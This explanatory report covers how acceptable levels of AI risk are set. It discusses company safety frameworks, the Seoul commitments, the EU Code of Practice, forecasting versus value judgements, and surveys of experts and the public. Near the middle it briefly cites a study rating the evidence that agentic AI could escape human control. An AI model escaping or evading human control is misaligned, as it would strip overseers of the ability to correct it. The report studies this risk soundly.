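# Using groups to judge how much AI risk is acceptable

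## What is a risk threshold, and who sets the ones used for AI?

Anyone who trains or releases a powerful AI system accepts some chance of harm in return for the benefits. For example, a system that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help a terrorist design a toxin. How much risk is worth taking is a normative judgement, meaning one about what people ought to accept, and measurement alone cannot settle it. One way to make this judgement is to ask a panel, which can be any group convened for the purpose, such as specialists, people with a stake in the outcome, or ordinary citizens chosen by lot.

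How much AI risk to accept became a practical question in 2023, when AI developers began to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's rules for when an AI system needs more safeguards and when the company will not train or release it. These rules need limits, and every limit implies a view of how much risk is tolerable, even if the company never wrote that view down.

### Risk, capabilities and red lines

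Risk here means the probability of a harm together with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths have the same expected number of deaths, one thousandth, but many people would treat them differently. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung reviewed practice in other industries for *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) and found that regulators commonly set separate limits for events that kill one person and events that kill many.

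A risk threshold is a probability and severity of harm above which someone has judged the risk too high. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a model example: a chance of less than 1% per year of economic damage above $500 million. Other fields routinely use such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

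A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets several in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One covers any system that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage, and deploy them. The definition contains no probability, so it does not show how likely an attack becomes once a model has this ability.

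A red line marks a capability or behaviour as unacceptable no matter what safeguards are in place. One example would be a ban on any AI system that can launch nuclear weapons without a human order. By contrast, a company may still sell a model that has crossed a capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough.

The terminology varies. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework called limits on capabilities "risk thresholds", while Stelling and colleagues use "risk tolerance" for the most risk a company will accept. Lawmakers have added a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Koessler and colleagues compare computation, capabilities and risk as bases for thresholds. Training computation is easy to measure but a very poor guide to harm. Risk is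 what people care about, but nobody can yet measure it reliably. Capabilities fall in between on both counts, which is why companies have settled on them.

### From an estimate to a decision

Suppose a developer estimates that releasing a model would add 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in ten thousand, to the probability that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. The developer compares this estimate with a threshold it set beforehand. If the estimate is lower, the release may go ahead. If it is higher, the developer adds safeguards, then repeats the estimate and comparison.

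Setting the threshold requires a value judgement. The risk estimate is a claim about the world that better evidence could show to be wrong, and comparing it with the threshold is arithmetic. But on the same evidence, a model could be released if the threshold is one in a thousand and kept in the laboratory if it is one in a hundred thousand. Further tests of the model would not show which threshold is right.

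Estimating a risk also involves value choices, because somebody has to decide what the estimate covers. Koessler and colleagues discuss these choices in detail. One is whether an estimate that looks twelve months ahead should count a harm that takes three years to arrive. Developing a biological weapon may well take that long. Another is whether to count workers who lose their jobs to an AI system, or only the people whom the system or its users harm directly. Dividing a risk more finely also changes what a given number means. US regulators once applied a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is only slightly looser than the earlier total of 90 in a million.

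Choosing the baseline is harder still. Criminals already attack computer networks without AI, so a sensible threshold would limit the increase in risk that a new model causes. That increase could be measured against a world without AI, a world with the rival models now on sale, or a world that also includes the models rivals will probably release soon. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting rivals' expected models in the baseline could lead each company to behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to do so.

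Whoever sets a risk threshold has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choose how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries instead of working through these questions themselves. Copying gives limited guidance because existing limits vary widely. For accidents that kill a thousand people, they range from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion. Maritime regulators did try a systematic calculation. They used airline revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method would work for AI, because much of AI's value to society, in basic science for example, may never appear as company revenue.

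### Using one kind of threshold to set the other

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Their aim is to tie these decisions to risk, which is what matters, through capabilities that testers can measure.

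The procedure starts with a limit on some harm, such as deaths from biological attacks. The company then builds a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to those deaths through misuse or theft. It uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without safeguards, and this level becomes the capability threshold. The company can then test for the ability directly instead of estimating the odds of a catastrophe again at every release.

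One argument for risk thresholds is that companies setting capability thresholds in 2024 seemed mostly to ask whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and not how likely the harm was. A capability threshold set that way can be too strict, because attackers may never get access to the model or society may strengthen its defences. Such thresholds can also be inconsistent, with one tolerating far more risk than another, and nobody would notice because they have no common unit. Koessler and colleagues concede that companies could fix the inconsistency with risk estimates alone, without a risk threshold. But a limit fixed in advance also prevents a company from looking at an estimate, however high, and deciding that the risk is acceptable. Regulators could use risk thresholds to set the outcome and let companies find the best way to reach it, so that the law does not lock in today's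 immature safeguards.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There is little data from past incidents, the events are rare and extreme, and researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues accept this, which is why they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding a threshold might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, whereas a strict rule would block the release.

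Another objection is that once a limit is fixed, companies that might have loosened it have a motive to produce low risk estimates instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the question among outside assessors, with one judging the chance that an attacker acquires a pathogen, another the chance of producing enough of it, and so on through to release. This would help, but probably not solve the problem. A fixed limit still seems worthwhile, because outsiders can use evidence to challenge a doubtful estimate, but they cannot challenge a tolerance for risk that exists only in executives' minds.

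Another worry is that people will never agree on a threshold, since the choice involves the value of a human life and the claims of future generations. Koessler and colleagues answer, persuasively, that companies already make these choices implicitly each time they release a model, so the difficulty is a reason to start early. They write that regulators are ultimately "the most legitimate actors" to choose, and mention public consultation as one way for regulators to hear from others. They do not propose figures, and their sample threshold for cybercrime uses the letters X and Y in place of the damage and the probability.

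### Who sets the limits now

AI companies mostly set their own risk thresholds. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, made voluntary promises to the British and South Korean governments. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies were to define these thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how they had decided on them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the thresholds.

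These promises leave companies a lot of discretion. The text does not define a trusted actor. A company may express its thresholds as capabilities, as estimates of risk or in other ways, so it can keep its promise without giving a probability of harm. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing risks and judging whether a framework is adequate, so a company that consults none of them can comply by saying so.

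According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, governments at the same summit agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, and planned to work on proposals with companies, civil society and academics before the next summit, in France.

The European Union has gone furthest in turning promises of this kind into procedure. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full the part that applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though a label such as "moderate" is enough. They must also set measurable "systemic risk tiers" for the main risks. The tiers must refer to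 model capabilities and may also refer to risk estimates, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must explain how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable and why that method is sound. It must also include a safety margin for error, for instance in case testers missed some of the model's capabilities. If it finds the risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, it must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

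*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, predicted that these rules would push companies towards safer practice. They may well do so by forcing companies to commit early. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that a company cannot loosen its tolerance just before a release. But the company still chooses the level of risk it considers acceptable. Signatories need only describe whether anyone outside the company, including governments, influences the decision to proceed, and if so, by what process.

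The Code gives groups of people a role before companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. Its list of ways to gather information about a risk includes expert panels, lay interviews, surveys and community consultations, and companies may use pooled forecasts to estimate how soon a model will reach the next tier. All of this concerns what AI systems do or will do. The rules on acceptance do not require companies to ask any of these people how much risk they would accept.

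### What the companies have written

Anthropic's framework shows how much the idea of an acceptable level of risk can change. The first version, from 2023, set out the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company abandoned that approach with version 3.0 in February 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

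Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it commits to the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. It also publishes Risk Reports, in which it explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks. It aims to have independent outsiders review these reports, but they would be checking a judgement Anthropic had already made rather than making it themselves. It does say that the recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and decided whose arguments for safety were adequate.

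The recommendations are close to risk thresholds. For the weapons capability described earlier, Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This standard limits how much the probability of harm may rise, but it doesn't specify a number.

Other developers had similar gaps in the versions that Stelling and colleagues examined in 2025. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it did not give the probability of such harm that it would accept. Its framework left all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", to the company's leadership. xAI named more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it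 also gave no probability. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and did not define the phrase. Meta's limit applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model no worse than those already available would not reach it. Some of this wording may have changed, because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions between February and July 2026.

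In a study published in December 2025 for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies that had published frameworks after Seoul against 65 weighted criteria. SaferAI researchers had adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The median overall score was 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%.

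| Company | Overall score | Setting a risk tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% |
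| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% |

Nine of the twelve companies scored below 10% on setting a risk tolerance. Four-fifths of this score depended on whether the company had defined a tolerance, and one-fifth on how it had set that tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%, almost entirely because it described in words the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud. No company received credit for a tolerance that put numbers on both severity and probability.

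The scores have weaknesses. They measure only what companies write down, so a company with careful private practices and a thin document scores badly, and the choice between 25% and 50% is partly subjective. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. These problems matter less for the last column of the table, where a zero means only that a framework contained nothing on the subject. A company could still have consulted people without mentioning it.

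To do well on that last criterion, a company had to have a structured way of getting the public's views on the company's risk tolerance, and to state when it would have to consult regulators. Eleven companies scored zero. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to "relevant high-quality research" and to information that companies share through industry forums.

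## Why can a forecast not say how much risk is acceptable?

If one of these companies wanted outsiders to help set its risk tolerance, it might well turn to forecasters, because researchers have spent decades learning how to draw probabilities out of groups and test them. Forecasters judge what will happen, and events can later show how accurate they were, but no event alone can settle how much risk is acceptable. Standard risk management separates forecasting from setting a risk tolerance. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes it, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, and on what basis, before it assesses any particular risk.

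### How organisers check a forecast

A good forecasting question has an answer that somebody can eventually look up. The organisers write down in advance what will count as a yes and by what date, collect probabilities, and wait. Then they score each forecaster, most often with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability p that the forecaster gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

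Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49, where lower is better. Organisers average the scores over many questions, and a forecaster who always answers 50% averages 0.25.

Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when p equals q, so reporting anything other than q makes the expected score worse.

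Organisers can also use a record of accuracy to give better judges more weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke built a method on this idea, known as the classical model, for estimating technical quantities that nobody can measure in time. Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions from their own field, whose true answers the organisers can check. For each quantity, an expert typically gives three figures that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

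The weights come from two scores, calibration and information (Hanea and Nane, *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*). Calibration measures how well the true values match the expert's figures. Over twenty questions, about one true value should fall below the lowest figure the expert gave for it, and about one above the highest. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since an expert could almost always be right by giving very wide ones. An expert needs to do well on both to get much weight.

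Credentials are a poor substitute for this test. *Expert elicitation* covers thirty-three applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015, in which fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance worked better than weighting them equally in all but one of those studies, although the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights.

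### What organisers can check when no event settles the question

The same experts could be asked what probability of catastrophe a company should accept when it releases a model, but no later event would show whether their answers were right. If the company accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the catastrophe happens, the forecast may have been too low, or the company may have been unlucky. Neither would show that 1 in 1,000 was too much to accept for the benefits on offer. A year without a catastrophe wouldn't show that the risk was acceptable either, just as someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely still took a risk they should not have taken.

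A judgement about acceptable risk has no outcome to check it against, so the organisers cannot calculate a Brier score or reward accuracy. They cannot write calibration questions either, because they would need risk tolerances already known to be correct. They could score panellists on factual questions and give the best forecasters more say over the tolerance, but skill at predicting when a valve will fail has no obvious bearing on how many deaths a new medicine's benefits would justify. Treating existing regulatory limits as the right answers would only reward panellists for agreeing with regulators.

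In practice the difference is smaller, because forecasts of rare disasters are also very hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1 in 10,000 chance this year and another gives it a 1 in a million chance. If nothing happens, their Brier scores differ by about one hundred-millionth. Organisers have to judge such forecasters by their record on more common events. Still, both forecasts are factual claims about the same event, and evidence may yet favour one of them.

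People who run normative elicitations have other checks, such as looking for inconsistent answers. A panellist who would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, but only a 1 in a million chance of a thousand deaths, for the same benefit, has probably misread something. They can repeat the question a month later, or describe the risk as a 99.99% chance of safety, and see whether the answer changes. They can test whether panellists know that 1 in 10,000 is a larger risk than 1 in 100,000. They can also ask for reasons and check the facts behind them. If a panellist opposes a release because the model could launch missiles, an engineer can say whether that is true.

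These checks can expose a confused answer and prompt a panellist to reconsider it. But two panellists may pass every check and still give risk tolerances that differ by a factor of a thousand.

### From a probability to a decision

A simple sum connects the two kinds of judgement. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if the harm occurs, and that holding it back brings neither. If the probability of harm is p, the expected value of release is (1 − p)B − pL. This is above zero, and release is worthwhile, when p is below a break-even probability p*:

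p* = B / (B + L)

Forecasters can estimate p, the probability of the loss, but p*, the highest acceptable probability, depends on how large the loss L is relative to the benefit B: p* = 1 / (1 + L/B). Panellists therefore only have to judge how many times larger the loss would be than the benefit, without putting a price on a life.

Two panellists, Ana and Tom, might study the same evidence and both forecast a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. Ana thinks the loss would be 999 times as large as the benefit, so her p* is 1 in 1,000 and she would release the model. Tom thinks it would be 999,999 times as large, so his p* is one in a million and he would not release it. Measured in units of B, the release has an expected value of about +0.9 for Ana and −99 for Tom. More evidence would lead them to the same decision only if it raised their forecast more than tenfold, so that Ana also refused, or lowered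 it more than a hundredfold, so that Tom also chose to release.

Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) makes the same point by comparing a batch of polio vaccine with a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. Even if tests gave both batches the same probability of being sound, a sensible person could accept the bearings and reject the vaccine. Someone might even be confident enough in the vaccine to give it to a pet monkey but not to a child.

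The calculation allows only two outcomes, when a real release could do anything from slight to enormous harm, and it puts benefits and losses on a single scale. It also gives holding back a value of zero, which is often wrong because the real alternative is to wait. Suppose that waiting six months for better safeguards would remove the danger and keep nine-tenths of the benefit. Releasing now is then better only if p is below 0.1B / (B + L). For Ana, that limit is 1 in 10,000, which equals her forecast, so she no longer has a reason to release now rather than wait. If a rival's model would cause some of the harm anyway, holding back also leads to losses, so p* rises.

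People may also reject weighing outcomes by their probability. An extremely cautious person might follow the minimax rule and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of a release is L, however unlikely, so this person would never release a model with any chance of catastrophe and has no p* above zero. Jeffrey thought minimax was far too cautious as a general rule, but he accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise and admitted that nobody had worked out when. An irreversible disaster is a natural candidate, but a fatal plane crash is also irreversible, so the same reasoning would rule out flying.

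A deeper objection is that the sum adds one person's gain to another person's loss as if the same person received both. The customers of an AI company may enjoy most of the benefit, while someone who has never used the product dies in an attack that it made easier. Many people believe that benefits to others, however large, do not entitle a company to put someone in serious danger without their consent. They might cap the risk to each person regardless of B, or insist on consent or compensation. They would still have to decide how small a risk must be to be acceptable without consent, because every driver imposes tiny risks on strangers without asking. It would be a mistake for a panel's organisers to force such people to state a ratio. The organisers could also ask each panellist whether there is any risk they would refuse however large the benefit.

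### Do values enter the forecast too?

Forecasters supply p and a panel supplies p*, but some philosophers think that values enter the factual side as well. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

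Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and they call Rudner's reasoning the argument from inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended it from the final conclusion to the earlier stages of research. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Other pathologists examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a group of seven did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each examination produced a different tumour count. The seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some of the slides, so they decided by majority vote. Their count led the state of Maine to relax its rules.

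A pathologist who classes every borderline slide as cancer protects the public but may burden industry with needless regulation, while classing them all as harmless does the opposite. Choosing a level of statistical significance involves a similar trade-off, because reducing false alarms in a given experiment means missing more real effects. A bigger experiment would reduce both errors, but even a two-year study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

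One reply, developed most fully by Jeffrey, is that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do with them. A vaccine researcher cannot know whether a doctor or a vet will use the result, and a probability would suit both where a single verdict of "accepted" would not. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He objected that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. But he admitted that his view looks odd compared with actual science, where textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to them.

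Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, concludes that Rudner and his successors have refuted neither Jeffrey nor the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that deciding what to believe differs from deciding how to act, and that only the second requires values. Henschen also responds to Douglas's example of the slides. If the borderline cases are hard to classify, a researcher can count them all as cancer, then count none of them, and use the two results as upper and lower bounds. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) go further in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, arguing that scientists can set standards of evidence without appealing to social values. They add that appealing to those values would make disputes harder to resolve, because people are even less likely to agree on them than on the evidence.

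Brown, in *For Values in Science*, describes a near consensus among philosophers who study science and values that value-free science is untenable, though Brown shares that view and calls the consensus "far from complete". Some defenders of the value-free ideal point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, because it states its uncertainties openly. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to translate its findings. *Inductive risk* (2022) takes a middle position, arguing that a perfect reasoner would not have to make value judgements that undermine the ideal, but sometimes should.

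Jeffrey's advice is sound for eliciting forecasts, so a company or regulator can follow it while philosophers still debate whether it describes science correctly. Forecasters should give a probability and leave it to others to say whether a system is "safe", because calling it safe involves a judgement about how much evidence is enough. They should also record the choices behind the number, such as which harms they counted, and show how much the number changes when they choose differently. Otherwise a company may count the same caution twice. For example, a forecaster might round 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 to be cautious, and a panel that believes the estimate is neutral might then add its own safety margin.

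Sometimes the evidence may not support a probability estimate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the quality of the evidence for and against each property that could contribute to AI systems escaping human control. It uses these ratings to label how plausible each property is, and does not estimate the probability of escape. When the evidence is weak, it recommends policies that would produce more, such as independent risk assessments and incident reporting. Labeling plausibility is more honest than inventing a probability, but nobody can compare a label with p*. Somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on, which was Rudner's question.

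### Is anyone an expert on values?

In the classical model, experts earn weight by being right about things the organisers can check, and nobody can earn it that way for a value judgement. Moral philosophers know the standard arguments and can often spot a contradiction, and a retired nuclear regulator will know what happened after earlier limits came into force. Both would be useful advisers to a panel, but that doesn't mean their own ratios of L to B deserve extra weight. Even people who believe that some moral judgements are true, and that some of us are better at making them, have no agreed way to identify those better judges.

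A further difficulty is that technical experts' hopes for a technology tend to go together with their beliefs about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he had emailed. He asked when humanity should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. He also asked how far they agreed with various statements about AI, including that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. On a five-point scale of agreement with that statement, experts who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

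People who trust that an AGI could be switched off have good reason to want it sooner, but wanting it sooner may also make them more likely to believe this. Field's survey cannot show which came first. Either way, a company that fills a panel with AI experts is also choosing a set of attitudes. Safety researchers and industry engineers differed sharply in the survey, although only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

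### A forecasting survey and a mixed one

Two large surveys from 2026 show the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey made up almost entirely of factual forecasting questions. Between 19 May and 10 June, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

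The institute also asked about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. Policymakers would want to know that rapid progress might raise the danger fivefold over the century, but they would also need to know what benefits it would bring and how to weigh them against the danger. The institute planned to ask about AI's benefits next. Even with perfect forecasts of both the risks and the benefits, Ana and Tom would still disagree.

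Forecasters also have to define their terms, but they can do so before the event. The institute asked experts when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave an even chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released them. Anyone can read the criterion and check the ruling, even if they think the distinction is too fine.

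The other survey is a Delphi study, in which anonymous panellists answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from privacy loss to weapons. Experts judged the severity only of the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

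With no new measures, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, it was still above 10% for five and at least 5% for all of them. The figures for four of the most severe risks were:

| Risk | Catastrophic harm, no new measures | Catastrophic harm, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
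| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers look much higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's 1% by 2030, but they mostly describe different things. In the Delphi study, a harm was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy or privacy. The institute's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part.

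The scale itself contains a value judgement. It places a million deaths on the same level as $100 billion, which implies $100,000 a death. The lower "substantial" level starts at one casualty or $1 million, which implies ten times as much per casualty. Saeri and colleagues did not intend these as exchange rates, and they needed some common scale to compare such different harms. They acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. When testing the scale, they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. A panellist who gave 20% to "catastrophic" may have had mass death in mind, or very costly crime. Anyone who weighs those harms differently would have to redo the ratings, and the published averages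 don't show how to do that.

The study also asked openly normative questions. Panellists rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk, with responsibility defined to include how far a group should take the lead. Most gave high ratings to governments and developers of general-purpose AI, and low or moderate ones to the public, whom they considered among the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues describe the remaining disagreement about who is vulnerable as "largely empirical", so better evidence could in principle resolve it, but they consider the disagreement about who is responsible "largely normative" because it depends on questions such as how much blame belongs to a distant cause.

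They are less careful when they move from probability to acceptability. They write that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable under most risk-governance frameworks, and call for urgent action. Many people would agree, particularly if they pictured a million deaths, but the limit comes from those frameworks. The survey never asked the 272 experts on the panel how much risk they would accept. A footnote describes 10% as a reference level for comparing the 24 risks rather than an objective threshold.

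## How can a person's answers be turned into an acceptable level of risk?

Since the late 1960s, researchers in engineering, psychology and medicine have asked people how much risk they would accept, or tried to infer it. Most now estimate the maximum acceptable risk, the highest added probability of harm a person would accept for a stated benefit. It plays the same role as the break-even probability p*, but respondents do not have to work out how many times larger the loss is than the benefit.

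Researchers can infer an acceptable level of risk from what people do, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay (revealed preferences), or from what people say in surveys about options that are usually hypothetical (stated preferences).

### What people already accept

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use accident statistics to work out how much technological risk society tolerates. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) explains that Starr assumed accident records show consistent patterns in what the public accepts, and that those patterns last long enough to guide new decisions. He estimated the risk of death and the value of the benefit for several activities, then plotted one against the other. He measured the benefit of mining by miners' wages, and the benefit of electricity by the national income that would be lost without it, about $1,000 per person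 per year.

Starr concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He also found that acceptable risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk. If these rules held, a regulator could estimate the benefits of an AI system, treat its dangers as involuntary, and read the limit off a graph.

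Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's data and got different rules. For voluntary activities, the best fit had risk rising with the 1.8th power of benefit instead of the third, and for involuntary ones the power was about 6. Starr's involuntary curve had only four points, and the one for natural hazards had no benefit figure, so its position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. The refitted curves also crossed, so there was no constant 1,000-fold gap between them.

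The wage data were no more reliable. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour as pay for the work itself, leaving only the premium for danger, the cubic relationship became roughly a straight line. Larger coal mines also paid better than small ones despite having fewer accidents, the opposite of what we would expect if miners were paid extra for danger. An equally reasonable method of estimating the benefit of electricity gave at most about $100 per person instead of $1,000. Starr had attached caveats to his figures, but Otway and Cohen thought other people were quoting the figures as if they were laws of behaviour.

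Better data would not fix every problem with inferring acceptable risk from past choices. Accident records show how dangerous an activity was, but people decide based on how dangerous they think it is. A miner may also take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby. Past choices may also have been bad ones. *Risk Within Reason* argues that society gives too much weight to unlikely but vivid dangers, such as terrorism and traces of carcinogens, and does too little about driving and diet. If regulators based a limit on these choices, they would repeat the same mistakes. For advanced AI, there are few past choices to use, because the public has had the technology for only a few years and has had little say in how companies release it.

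### Rating current and acceptable risk

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a study that directly asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies ranging from swimming to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with almost the same wording (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

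Some participants rated the risk of dying from each activity and others rated its benefits to society. Those rating risk gave the least risky activity a score of 10 and scored the rest relative to it, so an activity that seemed twice as risky got 20. Everyone then said whether each activity was too risky, acceptable as it was, or safe enough that it could be riskier. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one where extra safety would not be worth its cost. Anyone who thought an activity was too risky said how many times safer it would have to be, and anyone who thought it could be riskier said how many times riskier.

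These answers give a risk adjustment factor. It is 8 for someone who wants an activity to be eight times safer, 1 for someone content with the present level, and one half for someone who would accept twice the risk. The researchers averaged the factors using the geometric mean, which limits the pull of extreme answers, and then calculated:

acceptable risk = perceived risk / risk adjustment factor

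Here are some of the 2013 results from the participants who had rated risk. The factors are rounded, so dividing them does not always give the exact value in the last column.

| Activity | Perceived risk | Risk adjustment factor | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
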